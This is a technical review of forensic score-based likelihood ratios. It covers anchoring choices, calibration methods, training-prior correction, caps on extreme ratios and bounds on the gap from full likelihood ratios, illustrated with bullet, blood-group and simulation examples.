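The full likelihood ratio overwhelmingly favours A, since −3 is three standard deviations from A and seven from B. But an item at a distance of 3 from A could be at −3 or +3, and the score is 3 in both cases. Source B often produces items near +3, while A seldom produces items near either value, so an analyst who anchors on A and looks only at the distance concludes that the item probably came from B. An analyst who anchors on B instead gets a distance of 7, which puts the item at −3 or 11. B is very unlikely to produce an item at either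 value, so the ratio again favours A.

The item in this example is unusual, since only about one in 740 items from A falls at −3 or below. Even so, an expert who reported 27 to 1 for B would badly mislead a court. Neumann and Ausdemore argue that the same incoherence arises when the alternative is a whole population of sources.

### Anchoring on the questioned item

Anchoring on the questioned item does not solve this problem, although it would show how easily that item matches other sources. The item's true source is unknown, so nobody can collect more samples from it. The analyst can only hold the questioned item fixed and take new known samples. These come from the suspect's source under both hypotheses, so the scores have the same distribution under both and their ratio is always 1. That leaves only the ratio of the probabilities of the questioned item itself. This is the feature-based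 likelihood ratio, which the analyst used scores to avoid calculating.

Comparing the questioned item with known samples from other sources is the obvious solution, but Neumann and Ausdemore object that it changes the different-source hypothesis, under which the known item still comes from the suspect's pistol. This comparison also leads to the asymmetric construction, which uses the suspect's source in the numerator and the questioned item in the denominator. Neumann and Ausdemore think this construction is the most common in the literature, and it is appealing because it uses both items.

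The ratio is flawed because its numerator gives the probability of the score together with the known item, while its denominator gives the probability of the score together with the questioned item. A likelihood ratio must compare the probability of the same evidence under two hypotheses. The mismatch leaves an extra factor in the ratio, the probability of the known item divided by that of the questioned item.

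Morrison measured the error of these methods in a simulation where the true likelihood ratio was known for every comparison. Each item had one measurement, and the analyst had 30 samples from each of 100 sources. Modelling the measurements directly gave likelihood ratios within a factor of about 1.1 of the true values. Converting plain differences without any anchoring was off by a factor of about 1.6. Anchoring both sets of scores on the known item was no better, and the asymmetric construction was off by a factor of 1.5. Scores that already allowed for typicality were off by a factor of only about 1.2 after a similar conversion without anchoring, so the design of the score mattered more than the anchoring. An error of 1.6 is large here because the true ratios ran only from about 0.3 to 3.7, but the simulation did not test ratios in the thousands.

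Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe three ways a linguist can build different-author pairs. The linguist can pair texts by random authors with the disputed text, pair them with the suspect's text, or use only authors unconnected with the case. These options can give systematically different likelihood ratios, and little research shows which is best. Barlow et al. conclude that the expert has to justify the choice in every case, and an opposing expert can attack it.

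### Different questions or different information

Boonstra and colleagues hold that common-source and specific-source ratios differ only in the information they use, and they apply this view to Neumann and Ausdemore's simulation. They point out that its specific-source ratio used the exact average of the suspect's source, while its common-source ratio used only one sample from that source. The simulation therefore compared two sets of data, although Neumann and Ausdemore presented it as a comparison of two models for the same data. It also fixed the suspect's source at chosen values, one of them very rare, instead of drawing it from the population. Boonstra and colleagues accept the simulation's numbers but not the general conclusions drawn from them.

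They illustrate the point with DNA from two people who may be siblings, where the "source" is a pair of parents. If a laboratory has only the two profiles, it can calculate how much more probable they are if the people are siblings than if they are strangers. This is a common-source calculation. If it then obtains the profiles of one person's parents, it can test directly whether the other person is also their child, which is a specific-source calculation. The second ratio may be zero even if the first was large, because two strangers can resemble each other by chance. In their view, the first ratio was still the right one for the information the laboratory had. If the two people are siblings, the second ratio cannot be zero unless there has been a mutation.

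They answer the charge of incoherence in the same way. They say that the distances from A and from B are different data, so they naturally give different ratios, and that the order stops mattering once the analyst takes both sources into account. That is right if the analyst uses both distances. An item 3 from A and 7 from B can only be at −3, and the ratio is again 490 million in favour of A. But their equation combines the distance from one source with the *position* of the other, which is not enough, since the calculations in the table already used both positions and still disagreed.

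The information argument does not justify the asymmetric construction either. It applies to any ratio that compares the probability of the same evidence under two hypotheses, however limited that evidence is. But the asymmetric ratio uses different evidence in its numerator and denominator.

Boonstra and colleagues also qualify their defence. They say an expert should use the ratio that matches what is known, and may not calculate several and report the strongest. An expert who knows more than the model uses should also consider which way the extra knowledge would move the result. In their example, the suspect's source has a true value of 0, but the known sample and the questioned item both measure 5. The common-source ratio is 5.6 in favour of one source, but the specific-source ratio is 0.013, or about 75 to 1 against.

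The example is extreme, since a known sample would land that far from its own source's average less than once in a million times. A more ordinary case can also reverse the result. In the same simulated population, if the suspect's source averages 9, the known sample measures 10 and the questioned item measures 12, the common-source ratio is 1.2 and the specific-source ratio is 0.3. They differ because the known sample happened to be closer to the questioned item than its source's average is. Both camps agree on these numbers. A laboratory that has the pistol can largely avoid the problem by firing it more times to learn what its bullets are like on average.

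### Converting the scores

Once the laboratory has its two sets of scores, it needs a rule that assigns a ratio to every possible score. The rule should be calibrated, so that a reported ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) repeats a compact version of this definition, "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR", where LLR is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If an analyst treats the reported ratios as scores and computes their likelihood ratios, the numbers should not change.

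This definition implies that even a calibrated system can give misleading ratios. Suppose that the natural logarithms of its ratios follow a normal curve for same-source pairs, with an average of 3, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20. Then they must also follow a normal curve for different-source pairs, with an average of −3, and both curves must have a variance of 6, twice the same-source average. About 11% of same-source pairs will therefore get a ratio below 1, which wrongly supports the conclusion that they come from different sources.

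#### Density estimation

The most direct approach is to draw a smooth curve through each set of scores, then divide the height of the same-source curve at the observed score by the height of the different-source curve there. In kernel density estimation, the analyst draws each curve by placing a small bell curve on every training score in the set and adding up the bell curves. This assumes almost nothing about the shape of the score distributions, and the result is easy to explain because it is a ratio of two densities.

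But the analyst must choose the width of the small bells. Morrison chose 0.2 by looking at the plots. At 0.02 the ratio jumped erratically as the score changed, and at 2 it stayed close to 1 over a broad range of scores. Even at 0.2 the ratio rose with the score and then dropped sharply just above a score of 2, near the highest same-source score in the training data, so a pair that looked more alike would have received a lower ratio merely because the training data ended there.

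Assuming a normal curve for each set removes the need to choose a width but can make the reversal worse. Suppose same-source scores average 2 and different-source scores average 0. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 2 gives a ratio of 7.4 and a score of 4 gives 403. But if the standard deviation is 0.5 for same-source scores and 2 for different-source scores, a score of 2 gives 6.6 and a score of 4 gives 0.01. The pair that agrees better now favors different sources by about 100 to 1, because the narrow curve falls away much faster than the wide one.

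Forcing the two curves to have the same spread prevents this. The logarithm of the ratio then changes linearly with the score and equals zero halfway between the two averages. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both this method and kernel densities in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. They trained five small classifiers, each to detect one flaw of synthetic speech, and calibrated their outputs so that the five logarithms could be added into a single measure of evidence. Adding them assumes that the flaws are independent.

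#### Logistic regression

Logistic regression also draws a straight line, but it does not model the two sets of scores at all. The analyst labels each same-source pair 1 and each different-source pair 0, gives the two groups equal total weight, and finds the line that best predicts the labels:

ln(LR) = α + β × score

Suppose the fit gives α = −4 and β = 8. A score of 0.5 then gives a log likelihood ratio of 0 and a likelihood ratio of 1. A score of 0.87 gives a log likelihood ratio of 2.96 and a likelihood ratio of about 19.

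The method works with little data because only two numbers need estimating. If β is positive, a higher score always gives a higher ratio. Morrison cites work by Ali in which it was the most accurate of three methods when there were only 20 same-source scores, even where the score distributions had quite different shapes. One objection is that nothing in the calculation is a ratio of two probabilities. Morrison replies that when the two groups of scores really do follow normal curves with equal spread, the method gives the same result as the ratio of those curves, so its output can be interpreted the same way. Barlow and colleagues still call it relatively opaque, because it models the boundary between the two groups and a reader cannot see the distributions.

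#### Pool-adjacent-violators

The pool-adjacent-violators method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower likelihood ratio. The analyst sorts the training pairs from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for each same-source pair and 0 for each different-source pair. Seven pairs might give 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The 0 in fifth place breaks the rising order, so the method pools it with the two 1s before it and gives all three their average, 0.67. The sequence becomes 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1.

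These values are the shares of same-source pairs at each score. A share of 0.67 means odds of 2 to 1. The training set had four same-source pairs and three different-source pairs, so the likelihood ratio is 2 divided by 4/3, which is 1.5. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the pool holds two of the four same-source pairs (50%) and one of the three different-source pairs (33%).

The method follows the training data very closely. Its ratio stays constant within each pool and jumps at the edges, so a tiny change in score can change the ratio a lot. Morrison reports that Ramos and González-Rodríguez do not propose using it to calculate ratios for casework. They use it as a benchmark, to find the best result that any conversion could have achieved with a given set of scores.

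Morrison converted one set of scores with each of these methods, and the table shows how far a typical result was from the true ratio. The scores were ratios from a direct model of the measurements, so they reflected typicality before conversion.

| Method | What it assumes about the scores | Can a higher score get a lower ratio? | Typical error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-adjacent-violators | Only that higher scores mean more support | No | 1.2 |
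| Kernel densities | A smoothing width | Yes | 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | The logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line | No | 1.3 |
| Normal curves, equal spread | Bell-shaped and equally spread | No | 1.9 |
| Normal curves, separate spreads | Bell-shaped | Yes | 3.6 |

The different-source scores were heavily skewed, which violated the assumptions of both methods that assume normality. Logistic regression performed much better on the same scores, and its errors were mostly cautious, giving ratios too close to 1. Morrison prefers a more stable method to pool-adjacent-violators, despite the latter's lower error, because the questioned item in a court case is always new data.

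### What calibration needs and what it costs

None of these methods can correct for training scores that do not resemble the case. Negroni and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative calibration set makes the ratios unreliable, but a representative one can be hard to assemble. A linguist examining a threatening letter needs pairs of comparable texts by known authors, but genuine threats are rare, and matching the writers' dialect as well may leave too few texts. According to Barlow and colleagues, nobody has defined how similar the data must be to the case.

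One proposal avoids the need for calibration data when comparing authorship with LambdaG, a method whose score already has the form of a log likelihood ratio but tends to be too large for long or repetitive texts. The best adjustment proposed, the Hapax Correction, shrinks the score using a measure of how distinctive the text is for its length. In tests on 15 collections of texts, including emails, tweets and academic papers, it performed better than logistic regression about 45% of the time, and in 57% of the remaining tests it was within 5% of logistic regression. That is a good result for a method that needs no calibration data, but it depends on a score that is already almost a likelihood ratio. Other authorship systems produce only a measure of similarity, such as the cosine distance between embeddings in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios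 in Japanese* (2026), and they need a separate conversion.

Analysts also calibrate feature-based ratios, because a model of many measurements seldom fits well. Vergeer reports that, for glass, the standard model, which assumes normal distributions, had a Cllr (a measure on which 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative) of about 1. Reshaping the measurements to fit the model's assumptions lowered the Cllr to 0.15. A system that calibrated its ratios afterwards, on comparable casework data, reached 0.021.

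Vergeer thinks this performance has a drawback. An uncalibrated feature-based ratio is a similarity divided by a typicality, and an expert can say what each part means. Calibration replaces the ratio with whatever value has proved accurate for outputs of that size, so the result no longer splits into the two parts. Morrison is less troubled, since a score that already takes account of both should still reflect both after the conversion. The two positions are compatible, because the calibrated number may be the better guide to the strength of the evidence even though an expert cannot put a figure on how much of it comes from rarity.

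### Correcting for the training mix

Many classifiers and calibration methods output the probability that a pair is same-source. That probability depends on how many same-source pairs were in the training set, so the analyst has to remove this influence. As Noé and colleagues note, the prior in such a calculation is usually the proportion of each class in the training data. Dividing the output odds by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio:

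LR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [same-source training pairs / different-source training pairs]

Suppose the output is 0.95 and well calibrated. The odds are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If the training set had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the likelihood ratio is 19. If it had one same-source pair for every nine different-source pairs, the ratio is 19 divided by 1/9, which is 171.

The likelihood ratio for a given calibrated output depends on the proportions of same-source and different-source pairs. Suppose that, among 1,000 same-source and 9,000 different-source pairs, 100 get a calibrated output of 0.95. Of these, 95 are same-source and 5 are different-source. That is 9.5% of all same-source pairs and about 0.056% of all different-source pairs, so the likelihood ratio is 171. If there were 1,000 pairs of each kind and 100 again got an output of 0.95, the percentages would be 9.5% and 0.5%, and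 the ratio would be 19.

The correction can be large. The bullet forest had about 60 non-matches for every match, so if its vote share were a calibrated probability, a tied vote would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 60 in favour of a common source.

Omitting the correction understates the evidence when different-source pairs outnumber same-source pairs, and overstates it when same-source pairs are the majority. With nine same-source pairs for every different-source pair, an output of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, rather than 19. Correcting twice is also an error. If the software has already given the two groups equal weight, as in the usual form of logistic calibration, an output of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19 whatever the original numbers were, and dividing by 1/9 would inflate it to 171. A report should therefore state both the proportions and the weights.

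### Why very large ratios need a cap

The largest ratios are based on very little data, because they come from scores that different-source pairs almost never reach. Suppose a laboratory has 200 same-source pairs and 10,000 different-source pairs, and the pair in the case scores higher than all 10,000, as do 50 of the same-source pairs. Pool-adjacent-violators would divide 25% by zero and give an infinite ratio. Logistic regression would extend its straight line and might give a ratio of ten million, but that figure would depend on the assumption that the line stays straight at scores where there are no different-source pairs to check it against.

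A simple precaution is to pretend that one more different-source pair had scored as high as the pair in the case. The denominator becomes 1 in 10,001 and the ratio about 2,500. The data cannot support a much higher ratio. Even 2,500 may be too high, because 10,000 different-source pairs can come from only about 140 guns supplying one bullet each, and those pairs are not independent.

*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) derives a similar limit for a single yes-or-no characteristic that the questioned and known items share. If n of the L items in a database have the characteristic, the ratio is (L + 1) / (n + 1), which cannot exceed L + 1. A characteristic absent from a database of 1,000 items therefore gives a ratio of 1,001. Dividing L by n would instead give infinity, even with a database of one item.

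A cap may understate the largest ratios, and a laboratory can raise it only by collecting more data. One widely used version, the empirical lower and upper bound (ELUB), limits ratios in both directions, because a ratio of one in a million against a suspect's involvement can result from extrapolation, just as a ratio of a million in favour can.

### A recent system from start to finish

The iPhone study by McCarthy and colleagues used all these steps. Its hypotheses concern activities, such as driving or running, instead of sources, but the score is converted to a likelihood ratio in the same way. Volunteers carried four iPhones through 19 activities, including cycling, taking a lift and kicking a punching bag. For each minute, CatBoost combined the phone's stored readings into a score. CatBoost builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

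The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the training scores:

c(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))

Here s is the score, m is the score at which the two activities are equally probable, and w sets how steeply the probability changes. They converted c into odds, divided the odds by the ratio of the two activities in the training set, and limited the result with ELUB bounds. They had given rarer activities extra weight to balance the classes, so dividing by the unweighted ratio is correct only if the logistic curve was fitted without those weights.

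They did this for all 171 pairs of activities, and 167 of the systems had a Cllr below 1, which is better than always reporting a ratio of 1. The system for trains and trams was one of the four that failed, with a Cllr of 1.02. Of this, 0.94 came from the score's poor separation of the two activities and 0.08 from poor calibration. Converting a score into a likelihood ratio can correct the size of the ratios, but it cannot add information that the score lacks.

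With CatBoost, the choice of conversion mattered little. Averaged over all pairs of activities, Cllr was 0.504 with logistic regression, 0.511 with kernel densities and 0.546 with normal curves. The choice of classifier mattered much more. With logistic regression as the conversion, a random forest had a Cllr of 0.609, although it classified slightly more minutes correctly than CatBoost (86.6% against 85.0%). A single decision tree was right 83.3% of the time but had a Cllr of 1.305, so a court would have been better off without its ratios.

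A likely reason for the overconfidence is that the researchers fitted the curve to the training volunteers' scores. A single tree can sort its own training examples almost perfectly, so the curve is fitted as if the tree's answers were nearly always right. It then gives extreme ratios for new volunteers, and about one in six of those point the wrong way. Fitting the curve to a third group of volunteers, not used to train the classifier, would remove this source of overconfidence but would leave fewer people to train on.

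## How far a score-based ratio can be from the full likelihood ratio

Even a perfectly calibrated score-based ratio is right only on average over all the pairs that get the same score. The full likelihood ratios for those pairs may be very different. The difference between the score-based ratio and the full ratio is easy to calculate for blood groups, because a person's group does not vary from sample to sample.

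Suppose a suspect has the same blood group as a stain from a crime scene, and the score records only whether the two groups agree. In the United States, roughly 37.4% of people are O positive, 35.7% A positive, 8.5% B positive, 6.6% O negative, 6.3% A negative, 3.4% AB positive, 1.5% B negative and 0.6% AB negative. Two samples from one person always agree. The probability that samples from two strangers agree is the sum of the probabilities that both are O positive (0.374 × 0.374), both A positive (0.357 × 0.357) and so on, which is 28.4%. The score-based ratio for any match is therefore 1 / 0.284, or about 3.5.

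The full likelihood ratio depends on the blood group. It is 1 / 0.374, or about 2.7, for O positive and 1 / 0.006, or about 167, for AB negative. A court given the score-based ratio of 3.5 in both cases would slightly overrate the first match and greatly underrate the second.

The ratio of 3.5 is still correct for someone who knows only that the groups agree. When two strangers agree, both are O positive 49% of the time, both are A positive 45% of the time, and both are AB negative about one time in 8,000. Averaging the full likelihood ratio over all pairs of strangers who agree gives exactly the score-based ratio. In general, the score-based ratio for any score is the average of the full likelihood ratios over the different-source pairs with that score.

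Anchoring on the suspect would solve the problem for blood groups. Only 0.6% of strangers share an AB negative suspect's blood group, so the anchored ratio is 167, the same as the full likelihood ratio. Anchoring works this well because the suspect's blood group never varies, unlike the marks a pistol leaves.

### Scores that ignore typicality

Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, argue that a score must reflect typicality as well as similarity. If a score measures only similarity, equally similar pairs get the same score whether they are common or rare, and converting that score to a likelihood ratio cannot restore the difference.

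The simulation has one measurement per item. Source averages follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and items vary around their own source's average with a standard deviation of 1. One known source lies at 0, where sources are most common, and another at 2. For the source at 2, the table shows the true likelihood ratio for five questioned items. The last column gives the ratio that a method using only the distance would produce with unlimited data.

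| Questioned item | Distance from the known source | True likelihood ratio | Ratio from the distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

Items at 0 and 4 are equally far from the known source, but many other sources could have produced the item at 0 and few could have produced the one at 4. The true ratio for the item at 4 favours a common source, while the ratio calculated from the distance favours different sources. The errors for the items at 0 and 1 are smaller but disadvantage the suspect. Over 1,000 repetitions, ratios from scores that included typicality were closer to the true ratios than those from the other scores, as in Morrison's earlier simulation.

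Morrison and Enzinger also tested the crudest possible score, "match" or "non-match". In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had recommended declaring a match or non-match and then reporting how often such declarations are right and wrong. With a cut-off distance of 1 in this simulation, every match gets a ratio of about 2.6 and every non-match a ratio of about 0.43. Every cut-off they tried, from 0.1 to 2, did much worse than the continuous scores.

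Real recordings gave a similar result. The two researchers reproduced a case in which the questioned recording was a telephone call with office noise and the known one was a police interview with echo and ventilation noise. One score measured how well the call fitted a statistical model of the known speaker's voice. The other divided that fit by the fit to a model built from 105 other speakers. In tests on 61 further speakers, the first score had a Cllr of 1.018, slightly worse than always reporting a ratio of 1, and the second had a Cllr of 0.415. This is probably partly because some recordings fit every model well and others fit every model badly, so the raw fit is of little use until the analyst compares it with the fit to other speakers.

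Morrison and Enzinger argue that a similarity score is a reduced version of a measurement the analyst already has. They reject the defence that using a score is like measuring an object's width instead of its length, which would give a different likelihood ratio but not a wrong one. They are right that a laboratory holding the full measurement needs a reason to use less of it. For glass or simulated data there may be none, but for bullets the reason is that nobody has a trustworthy probability model of the full measurement.

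*Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (2025), also by Morrison, uses simple examples to show that replacing each measurement with its percentile rank in the population does not properly account for typicality. Ranking does shrink small gaps between measurements more where sources are rare, so rare items that agree look more alike. But very unusual items all rank near 100%, so they look identical even when they are far apart. The paper recommends abandoning similarity scores, usually in favour of a common-source model of the measurements, since laboratories seldom have enough data about one suspect's source. Neumann and Ausdemore object to scores just as strongly but regard common-source models as irrelevant to most cases.

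A laboratory that buys its comparison software may not know whether the score includes typicality, because the vendor can keep the calculation secret. A score can also measure typicality against the wrong population. Morrison and Enzinger cite earlier work in which such scores performed much worse than those that used the relevant population.

### How often the gap would matter

Garton and colleagues accept that the two ratios can differ without limit. They ask instead how often the difference would change a juror's mind.

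In their first example, items from the suspect's source have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The averages of other sources also have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so the suspect's source is typical. The score is the squared difference between the known and the questioned item. The full likelihood ratio uses the exact distribution of the suspect's source, so it depends only on the questioned item.

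If the known item measures 2 and the questioned item −2, the full ratio is about 7 × 10⁻²¹ and the score-based ratio about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so they differ by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁹. This difference matters little in practice, because either ratio would convince anyone that the sources differ. Such measurements would also practically never occur, because the known item would have to lie ten standard deviations from the average of its own source.

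Much more ordinary values cause a worse problem. If the known item measures 0.3 and the questioned item 0.6, the score-based ratio is 2.2, in favour of a common source. The full ratio is 0.067, or 15 to 1 against. The questioned item is three standard deviations from the average of the suspect's source but unremarkable for the population. It resembles the known item only because the known item fell by chance on the same side of that average. About 13% of items from a source fall at least as far from its average as the known item did.

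Garton and colleagues then simulated 5,000 data sets. When the items came from different sources, the score-based ratio was more than 22,000 times the full ratio in about 20% of cases. Most of these differences would not matter to a juror. For example, with a known item at 0 and a questioned item at 1.3, the full ratio is about 1 in 130 million and the score-based ratio is about 1 in 4,800.

To check how often a juror would notice the difference between the score-based and full likelihood ratios, they placed both on a verbal scale. Ratios of 1 to 10 are "limited" support, 10 to 100 "moderate", and so on up to "very strong" above 10,000, with equivalent categories below 1. In 100,000 simulations for each of four settings, the two ratios fell into the same category in 69% to 99% of different-source cases, depending on the setting, and in 87% to 93% of same-source cases.

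These figures somewhat overstate how well the score-based ratio agrees with the full ratio, because the categories at the two ends have no outer limit. A ratio of 1 in 20,000 therefore counts as agreeing with a ratio of 1 in a trillion. Agreement was close to certain only in the most extreme categories that the score could reach. In the middle of the scale, where a likelihood ratio is most likely to change the outcome of a close case, the score was a less reliable guide to the full ratio.

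### What the bounds guarantee

The general result of Garton and colleagues follows from the averaging fact. Take all the different-source pairs that have a given score. Their full likelihood ratios average to the score-based ratio, and none of them can be negative. If more than a tenth of them were above ten times the average, those pairs alone would make the average larger than it is. Therefore:

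P(LR > 10 × SLR | score, different sources) ≤ 1/10

For same-source pairs, the quantity that averages correctly is 1/LR, whose average is 1/SLR. The same reasoning gives:

P(LR < SLR / 10 | score, same source) ≤ 1/10

If the items come from different sources, the probability that the full ratio is at least 10 times the score-based ratio is at most 1 in 10. For example, if the score-based ratio is 1 in 100,000, the full ratio is below 1 in 10,000 with a probability of at least 90%. The same rule applies to other factors, so for a factor of 100 the limit is 1 in 100.

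Garton and colleagues also tested the bounds on a random forest. They trained it to distinguish same-source from different-source pairs, using 20,000 simulated pairs, half of each kind, with five measurements per item. They then used kernel densities to convert the forest's votes into ratios and compared these with the exact likelihood ratios for 20,000 new pairs. The table shows how often the full ratio stayed within the stated factor, with percentages rounded.

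| Factor | Minimum guaranteed by the bounds | Different-source pairs with LR below factor × SLR | Same-source pairs with LR above SLR ÷ factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 99% | 100% |

The forest did much better than the guarantee. But no laboratory could train one this way, because the simulation used 30,000 items from the suspect's source for training alone. The forest also used the measurements of both items, not just the differences between them, so it could learn which questioned items were typical of the suspect's source and which were typical of the population. The simulation was therefore an easier test than the bullet forest would face.

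For different-source pairs, the bound limits how far the full ratio can rise above the score-based one, so the score will seldom make the evidence against an innocent suspect look much weaker than it is. For same-source pairs, the bound limits how far the score-based ratio can exaggerate the case against a guilty suspect. Neither bound limits how far the score-based ratio can exaggerate the case against an innocent suspect, which is a more worrying error than either.

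Such exaggeration can be systematic. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10% of the pistols in a region came from one production batch and leave indistinguishable marks, while every other pistol leaves unique marks. A laboratory compares bullets from random pairs of different guns and finds that they match 1% of the time, when both guns come from the batch (0.1 × 0.1). If same-gun bullets always match, the score-based ratio for a match is 100. But an innocent suspect's pistol can match the questioned bullet only if it belongs to the batch, and the full ratio is then 1 / 0.1, or 10, because 10% of pistols leave those marks. The score-based ratio is therefore ten times too high for every innocent suspect whose pistol matches.

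Garton and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cannot show how small the full ratio is in such cases. They respond that high scores for different-source pairs are rare, and that a laboratory can measure how rare. More generally, a correct score-based ratio averages 1 over all different-source pairs, so no more than 1 in 1,000 such pairs can reach a ratio of 1,000. This limit is reassuring when the police have one suspect and independent reasons for suspicion. But if they found the suspect by searching a database of 10,000 guns, the guns of up to ten innocent owners could have reached that ratio.

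A court also does not know which of the two bounds applies, since that depends on whether the suspect's gun fired the bullet. It can only weight them by the probability of each hypothesis. With a score-based ratio of 1,000 and even prior odds, the probability of a common source is 99.9%, and the probability that the full ratio is below 100 is at most about 10%. If the prior odds are instead 1 to 1,000, the two hypotheses become equally probable, and the limit rises to 55% (half of 10% plus half of 100%). The guarantee is therefore weakest when the prior odds are low, which is when a case depends most on the forensic evidence.

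### What the bounds assume

Garton and colleagues address only the specific-source question. They assume that the known item has the same distribution under both hypotheses and that the two items vary independently once the suspect's source is fixed. Both assumptions are reasonable for that question, but independence fails for the common-source question, where the two items share an unknown source under one hypothesis.

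The averaging argument holds without independence, but only if the same two models produce both ratios, and this condition is easy to break. A laboratory with a single set of scores from random pairs of people would report 3.5 for every blood-type match. If the suspect is AB negative, the full ratio is 167 for every stranger who matches, 47 times the score-based ratio. The bound would allow a gap that large in at most about 2% of such matches, but here it occurs in all of them. The same problem arises with the bullet forest if a laboratory uses pairs from many guns to convert its votes into a ratio, then presents that ratio as evidence about one suspect's pistol.

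The bounds apply to the true score-based ratio, which a laboratory can only estimate. If the estimated score densities are wrong, the reported ratio may be far from the true one. Garton and colleagues point out that laboratories often estimate these densities from dependent pairs, a case the paper's results do not cover without further assumptions.

They also proved that, over same-source pairs, the average logarithm of the full ratio is never smaller than that of the score-based ratio, so a score tends to move the ratio towards 1. They expect the gap to widen with more measurements, because the full ratio usually becomes more extreme and the score-based ratio may not change as much. This mostly makes the score cautious. But their simulations had at most ten measurements per pair, while a single bullet land has more than a thousand heights, so the simulations are a poor guide to the size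 of the gap for bullets.

### Better on average

Boonstra and colleagues ask whether a court that uses the score-based ratio makes better decisions than a court that does not, rather than whether the ratio is close to the full one. They prove that adding any new information, and updating the probabilities correctly, lowers the expected loss of the best decision or leaves it unchanged. Their proof needs only elementary properties of likelihood ratios, whereas earlier proofs used proper scoring rules.

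The result is intuitive because a decision-maker who receives more information can always act as before. If acting differently is better for some values of the information, the average outcome improves, and otherwise it stays the same.

Blood groups can show what a court gains by using the full likelihood ratio. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 3 to 1 that the suspect left the stain. Suppose also that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the court should convict only when the odds exceed 10 to 1. Without the blood evidence, it acquits. A score-based ratio that uses only whether the groups agree raises the odds to about 10.5 to 1 for any match, so the court convicts. The full ratio also uses the group itself. An O positive or A positive match then raises the odds to only about 8 to 1, so the court convicts only when the group is rarer.

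| Blood evidence | Guilty suspects acquitted | Innocent suspects convicted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Whether the groups agree | 0 | 7.1 | 71 |
| The group itself | 55 | 0.4 | 59 |

The score lowers the cost from 75 to 71, as the theorem requires, and the full information lowers it to 59. But the score also leads the court to convict about seven innocent people, nearly all of them O positive or A positive. The court would have acquitted them if it had heard either the full evidence or none. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the average over many cases. An innocent defendant with a common blood group is worse off with the score, and its benefits in other cases do not justify that harm to the defendant.

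Boonstra and colleagues make clear that the improvement is an average, so it may not occur in a particular case. The theorem also assumes a correct update. If the laboratory's ratios are overconfident, the expected loss can rise, as it would have with the single decision tree in the iPhone study. The theorem also compares using a score with ignoring it, whereas a court in practice often chooses between a score and an examiner's opinion.

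Vergeer used the same kind of reasoning to rank the main classes of system, assuming that all of them are well calibrated. Specific-source models of the measurements performed best and common-source scores worst, but every class was better than using the prior odds alone. The better systems were generally harder to build because they need more data about the suspect's source. But the common-source model of the measurements performed well and was fairly easy to build. Morrison also recommends this kind of model.

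Vergeer defends using a common-source model when there is a named suspect, with an example from DNA. Until the laboratory tests the suspect, his profile is as uncertain as that of anyone else in the population, even though his name is known. If a share γ of the population has the profile in question, the probability that both samples show it is γ if they come from one person and γ² if they come from two. The ratio is 1/γ, which is also what the specific-source calculation gives. The two calculations need not agree for bullets, where measurements vary within a source, but the example undermines the claim that a common-source model is of no use once the police have a suspect.

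### When a learned score loses nothing

If all the pairs with a given score have the same full likelihood ratio, the average of those ratios is the same value, so the score-based and full ratios are equal. This happens if the score ranks every pair exactly as the full ratio does and gives equal scores only to pairs with equal ratios. The scale of the score does not matter, because converting the score to a likelihood ratio restores the correct size. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* similarly notes that, for scores that include typicality, only the order has meaning until the analyst converts them.

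A classifier can in principle learn such a ranking. Suppose it is given the blood groups of both samples, not just whether they agree, and is trained with log-loss on equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs. Both samples are AB negative in 0.6% of same-source pairs and 0.0036% of different-source pairs, so the best output is 0.994, or odds of 167 to 1. For two O positive samples the figures are 37.4% and 14.0%, and the best output is 0.73, or odds of 2.7 to 1. These odds equal the full likelihood ratios, though Garton and colleagues warn that random-forest votes cannot be interpreted this way.

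Training a classifier only to minimise misclassification would not produce this ranking. The full ratio is above 1 for all eight groups, so with equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, the rule "same source if the groups agree" makes the fewest possible errors. A classifier that scores every match 1 and every other pair 0 is therefore optimal, and its score-based ratio is 3.5 for every match, whatever the group. In this example, training for correct decisions alone can lose as much information as the crudest hand-made score.

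The classifier also needs inputs that contain the information needed to judge rarity. The seven features of the bullet forest describe how well two lands agree. Some may reflect rarity indirectly, since a land with many striae has more that can match, but none measures how common a pattern is among other barrels, and more training could not make up for that. A network that works on the whole image receives this information but may not use it.

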